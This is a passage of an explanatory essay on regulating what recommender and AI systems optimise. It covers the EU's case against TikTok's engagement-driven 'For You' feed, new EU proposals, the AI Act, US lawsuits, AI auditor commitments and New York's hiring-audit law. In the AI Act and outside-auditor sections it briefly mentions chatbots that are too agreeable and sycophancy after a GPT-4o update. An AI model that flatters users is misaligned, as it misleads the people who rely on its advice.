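The company writes the assessment, so it is the first to decide what counts as a risk. Isola compared the reports that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok produced from 2023 to 2025. Facebook and Instagram did not list well-being as a separate risk area, arguing that effects on health are relevant to every area, and they did not analyse the effects of designs that maximise engagement. TikTok's 2023 report identified ten systemic risks, but none of them referred to excessive use. In 2024, the year the European Commission began investigating it, TikTok added a category that included online well-being.

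An independent auditor, paid by the company, must then check each year whether the company has met its duties. The auditor can confirm that the company followed a sensible procedure for assessing risks without learning whether its feed makes anyone worse off.

Outside researchers are more likely to ask that question. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request a large platform's internal data to study systemic risks. That same month, the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, as Respekt's *TikTok vede uživatele do králičích nor smutku, říká Evropská komise* reports. Researchers can publish what they find but cannot order a company to change.

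The Commission can require those tests and force a change. It supervises the largest platforms, can demand internal documents and explanations of their algorithms, and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, has specialists who gather technical evidence for these cases.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that the company can contest. All three sets came closer to addressing the system's objective than a check of the company's paperwork would, but only the last dealt mainly with ranking.

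The February findings were about features that keep people using the app, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

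In July the Commission turned to the settings on minors' accounts. It objected in *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) that anyone, even without a TikTok account, may be able to see what a minor posts publicly. Changing such a default can protect children without affecting what the feed optimises. TikTok responded more mildly this time, saying it would review the findings and work constructively with the regulator (Foo, 2026, for Reuters).

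The November findings concern the "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a person already watches. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026) describes how this can lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the ranking gives viewing time priority over that request, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. The Commission is therefore questioning the use of viewing time as a proxy. It wants TikTok to stop using it as a signal for recommendations, give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and test the algorithm regularly.

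*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They did not need the exact algorithm. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because their concern was repetition rather than any single video. Officials told reporters that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere.

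An investigator could test the "not interested" button by creating accounts, watching many weight-loss videos on each, pressing the button and then counting how many such videos appear in the feed over the following weeks. If the number fell from 30 in every 100 videos to 10, then returned to 28 two weeks later, the button would have had only a brief effect. This would show that the feed overrides a stated preference, but measuring harm to mental health would require other evidence, such as comparing users' well-being with and without the repetition.

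The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. Secrecy protects the tests from Goodhart's law, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good. TikTok, however, has the right to examine the evidence. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) quotes a TikTok statement that calls the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and says the platform gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

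TikTok had already collected some relevant evidence. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and summarised by Martin, when TikTok introduced design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about a tenth of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing a group this large with other users might show whether the changes worked, though one death cannot show what they would have prevented. A regulator with access to the results as they arrived could also decide when withholding a protection was no longer acceptable.

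Almost three years after the case began, the Commission has not made a final decision about TikTok's recommender. TikTok can reply in writing, and the board of national regulators gives its opinion, before the Commission decides whether to find a breach and impose a fine. TikTok could also offer commitments that the Commission makes binding, as it did in December 2025 to settle a separate complaint about advertising. In July 2026 the Commission also made preliminary findings against Meta, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

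### Would a different signal help?

The TikTok case provides more evidence about remedies that fail than about ones that work. The Commission considers TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, and thinks parental controls require time and skill that many parents lack. It found that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. None of these tools changes the recommender's objective, so the recommender continues to counteract them.

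Changing the signals goes further, but the result depends on what replaces them. If TikTok stopped using viewing time and relied more on comments and shares, it could repeat what happened in 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking weights to reduce passive viewing and ended up rewarding arguments. Explicit preferences are safer in this respect, but most people rarely state them, and a person may press "not interested" because they have already seen a video rather than because the subject upsets them.

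The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026) reviews research on how well different policy measures work, including gaps and points of debate. An experiment could fill one of these gaps before the Commission imposed a remedy on everyone. TikTok could remove viewing time from the ranking for a random tenth of adult users for six months, and researchers could compare the sleep, mood and satisfaction of the two groups. This would require TikTok to accept measures of success other than time spent on the app, and the Commission to accept that its remedy might make no difference.

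### New European proposals

The Commission has meanwhile proposed two laws that would spare it from proving each risk case by case. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, covers social media, video platforms, games, app stores and chatbots that children use. The DSA already requires platforms to protect minors, but in general terms, and the Commission needed more than 60 pages of guidelines to explain what platforms might do (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The KIDS Act would turn some of these design choices into specific legal requirements. The largest platforms would also have to prove compliance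 through independent audits, according to National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*.

Accounts of the rule on recommendations differ. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes a requirement to drop implicit engagement signals for minors, while Martin describes a ban on relying solely on engagement signals. A company could easily satisfy the ban Martin describes without changing much. In the earlier example of the posts about buses and cyclists, the survey answer needed a weight above 2.5 to change the order. If a company gave it a weight of 0.1, the feed would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the order would stay the same.

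The Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November, would let users of any age switch off infinite scroll and autoplay. Companies could leave both features on until a user objected. Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet* reports that a campaigner from EDRi, a digital rights organisation, argued that an opt-out should not automatically count as enough. An Irish parliamentary committee wants such features off by default. The Irish Times' *Addictive online features should be disabled by default* (2026) reports that the committee also suggested letting the Irish regulator gather information before it opens a formal investigation. This could help a regulator that suspects a fault but lacks the data to justify a case.

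### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems according to their use. Its "high-risk" uses include many of the decisions discussed earlier, such as screening job applicants, judging eligibility for public benefits and evaluating what pupils have learned in order to steer their lessons. The tutoring program would probably count as high-risk. Robodebt's averaging might fall outside the law, because the law's definition of AI is not meant to cover simple calculations that follow rules people wrote.

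The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to state in its technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for. The developer must also identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and collect data on its performance after release. If the system keeps learning in use, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.

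But the developer chooses the metrics, and for most of these uses it also certifies its own compliance. The tutoring company could write that its program optimises completed exercises, show that the count rises in every group of pupils and monitor the count after release. A regulator would have the right to see the documents and could order corrections or withdraw a dangerous system from the market, but it would need a separate measure of pupils' understanding to know that anything was wrong.

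These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that seriously harms people through manipulation or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

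A ban on manipulation covers extreme cases, but it would be difficult to apply to a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable with everyone. Social media recommenders are not on the high-risk list, so they still fall mainly under the DSA.

### Juries and settlements in the United States

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in a case about the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She argued that the companies designed their products to keep young people using them and that this damaged her mental health. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the case focused on the companies' own design choices.

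According to Dagens PS, the jury decided by ten votes to two and awarded 6 million dollars, of which Meta was to pay 70 per cent, or 4.2 million. Both companies said they would appeal. At its 2025 revenue of 201 billion dollars, Meta takes in 4.2 million about every 11 minutes. The maximum EU fine for a company with that revenue would be about 12 billion dollars. But many other families and school districts have brought similar lawsuits, and the prospect of paying thousands of plaintiffs could influence a company more than one award does.

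A trial can bring out internal documents that no regulator has asked for, and it lets an injured person challenge a design directly. But the jury decides whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so harmed the plaintiff. An award of damages leaves the company free to choose its own remedy, including what its feed should optimise instead. The verdict also comes after the harm, in this case more than a decade after the plaintiff began using the products.

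Settlements can change a product's design. In August 2026, Meta agreed with 29 states to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram by default, Dagens PS reports. Defaults tend to have more effect than optional tools because people have to opt out of them. A time limit reduces exposure to a poor objective, but the company can still rank posts as before during those two hours.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

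The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments signed in September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. An audit of internal controls usually checks whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. Such an audit could confirm whether OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before a launch, as it promised after the GPT-4o update. To judge the objective itself, the auditor would also need conversations, experimental results and evidence of what happened to users after they took a chatbot's advice. A company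 that disagrees with a finding could launch anyway unless the standards give the auditors some authority over releases.

### New York City's hiring law

A legal requirement to audit can fail. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that they use such a tool.

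In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so. Applicants and researchers therefore cannot tell whether an employer that has posted no report is exempt or is ignoring the law.

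The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they do not know that an employer has used it on them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

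Full compliance would still leave most of the objective unexamined. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, the share of one group that a tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most-selected group. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It does not test whether the tool predicts who will do the job well, so a tool that picked applicants at random would get nearly perfect ratios. The law also sets no minimum ratio, although a low one could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

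The ratio becomes a proxy for fairness once suppliers build tools to achieve it. They can make real improvements, but they can also pass more people from a group at the screening stage, knowing that employers will reject them at interview. Combining data from different jobs, such as two jobs screened by one tool, can hide a problem without anyone intending it.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
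|---|---|---|---|
| Office job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse job | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 1.21 |

Women do worse than men in each job but better in the combined figures, because most women applied for the job with the higher pass rate. An auditor who saw only the last row would find that men passed at 0.82 times the women's rate, above the usual American warning level of 0.8. The pymetrics models had a milder version of this problem, passing overall but failing for some jobs.

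### Objections to regulating objectives

A regulator can also choose a bad proxy, and impose it on far more people than any company serves. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the KIDS Act would apply directly and uniformly in every EU country, with few ways to deviate. If its preferred signals suited some children badly, no EU country would still have the old rules for comparison. This is a good reason for laws to prohibit signals known to cause harm, or to require evidence that a feed serves its users, instead of prescribing a formula. A regulator could also introduce a rule in a few places first. But not regulating would not produce variety, because a platform already applies its own objective to hundreds of millions of people who did not choose it.

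Critics also doubt that officials understand products better than the people who make them. In a statement from the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), Patrick Grady accuses EU officials of "cosplaying product managers" and confusing attention with addiction. Grady points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a definition based on "excessive" use might also cover books and television.

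The evidence on addiction is disputed. An expert commission of *The Lancet Psychiatry* believes there is enough evidence for binding rules on persuasive design, according to ABC Color's *Expertos piden abordar el uso problemático de internet* (2026). It cites estimates that problematic internet use could affect more than 10 per cent of the world's population. That category also includes compulsive gaming, shopping and pornography, so the figure does not measure the effect of social media feeds. The commission also stresses that internet use is not inherently harmful.

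However, a feed can use a poor objective without causing a clinical disorder. If someone asks for fewer videos about dieting but keeps getting them because they watch them to the end, we can see that the feed isn't doing what they asked without diagnosing an addiction. Companies know much more than regulators about how people use their products, but they have less incentive to find out whether that use is good for people. The Commission's complaint about night-time use is that TikTok disregarded relevant information it had. Laws that require companies to share what they know make better use of their expertise than laws that defer to it.

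A metric written into law may also outlast its usefulness. The 0.8 warning level for impact ratios comes from American federal guidelines issued in 1978. Once suppliers have built software around a legal metric and auditors have built businesses on it, replacing it becomes expensive, and companies may stop looking for better metrics. General duties such as the DSA's avoid this by letting regulators change their tests as companies adapt. But companies then find it harder to know what the law requires, and Grady predicts arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the goal and the kinds of evidence it accepts, while keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

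### Reviews, appeals and local overrides

Laws also differ in how easily people can correct them, or the systems they govern, after a mistake.

| | Scheduled review | What an affected person can do | Who can override the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | By November 2027, then every five years | Appeal against the removal or demotion of their own posts | Users, by choosing a feed that does not profile them |
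| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Yearly for the list of uses | Ask for an explanation of certain decisions about them | The staff who supervise the system |
| Local Law 144 | None | Complain to the city about a missing audit or notice | The employer |

A scheduled review helps only if somebody has to bring new evidence to it. Legislators could make a required metric expire after, say, four years unless the regulator showed that it still tracked the goal. The burden of proof would then fall on those who wanted to keep the metric rather than on those it had harmed.

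Permission to override a system also does little by itself. American doctors made the final decision on most admissions to the care programme described earlier, yet they corrected very little of the software's bias. Staff need time to examine a case, information the system did not use, and some assurance that their employer will not punish them for disagreeing. An organisation should record their overrides, because a teacher who keeps reversing the tutoring program's choices may have noticed a fault that affects every school.

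A user who wins an individual appeal gets one post restored, but the ranking stays the same for everybody else. Collective action can challenge the rule itself, as the class action over Robodebt did. EU law allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many users when a platform breaches the DSA. They would still have to prove the breach, and the company would hold much of the evidence.
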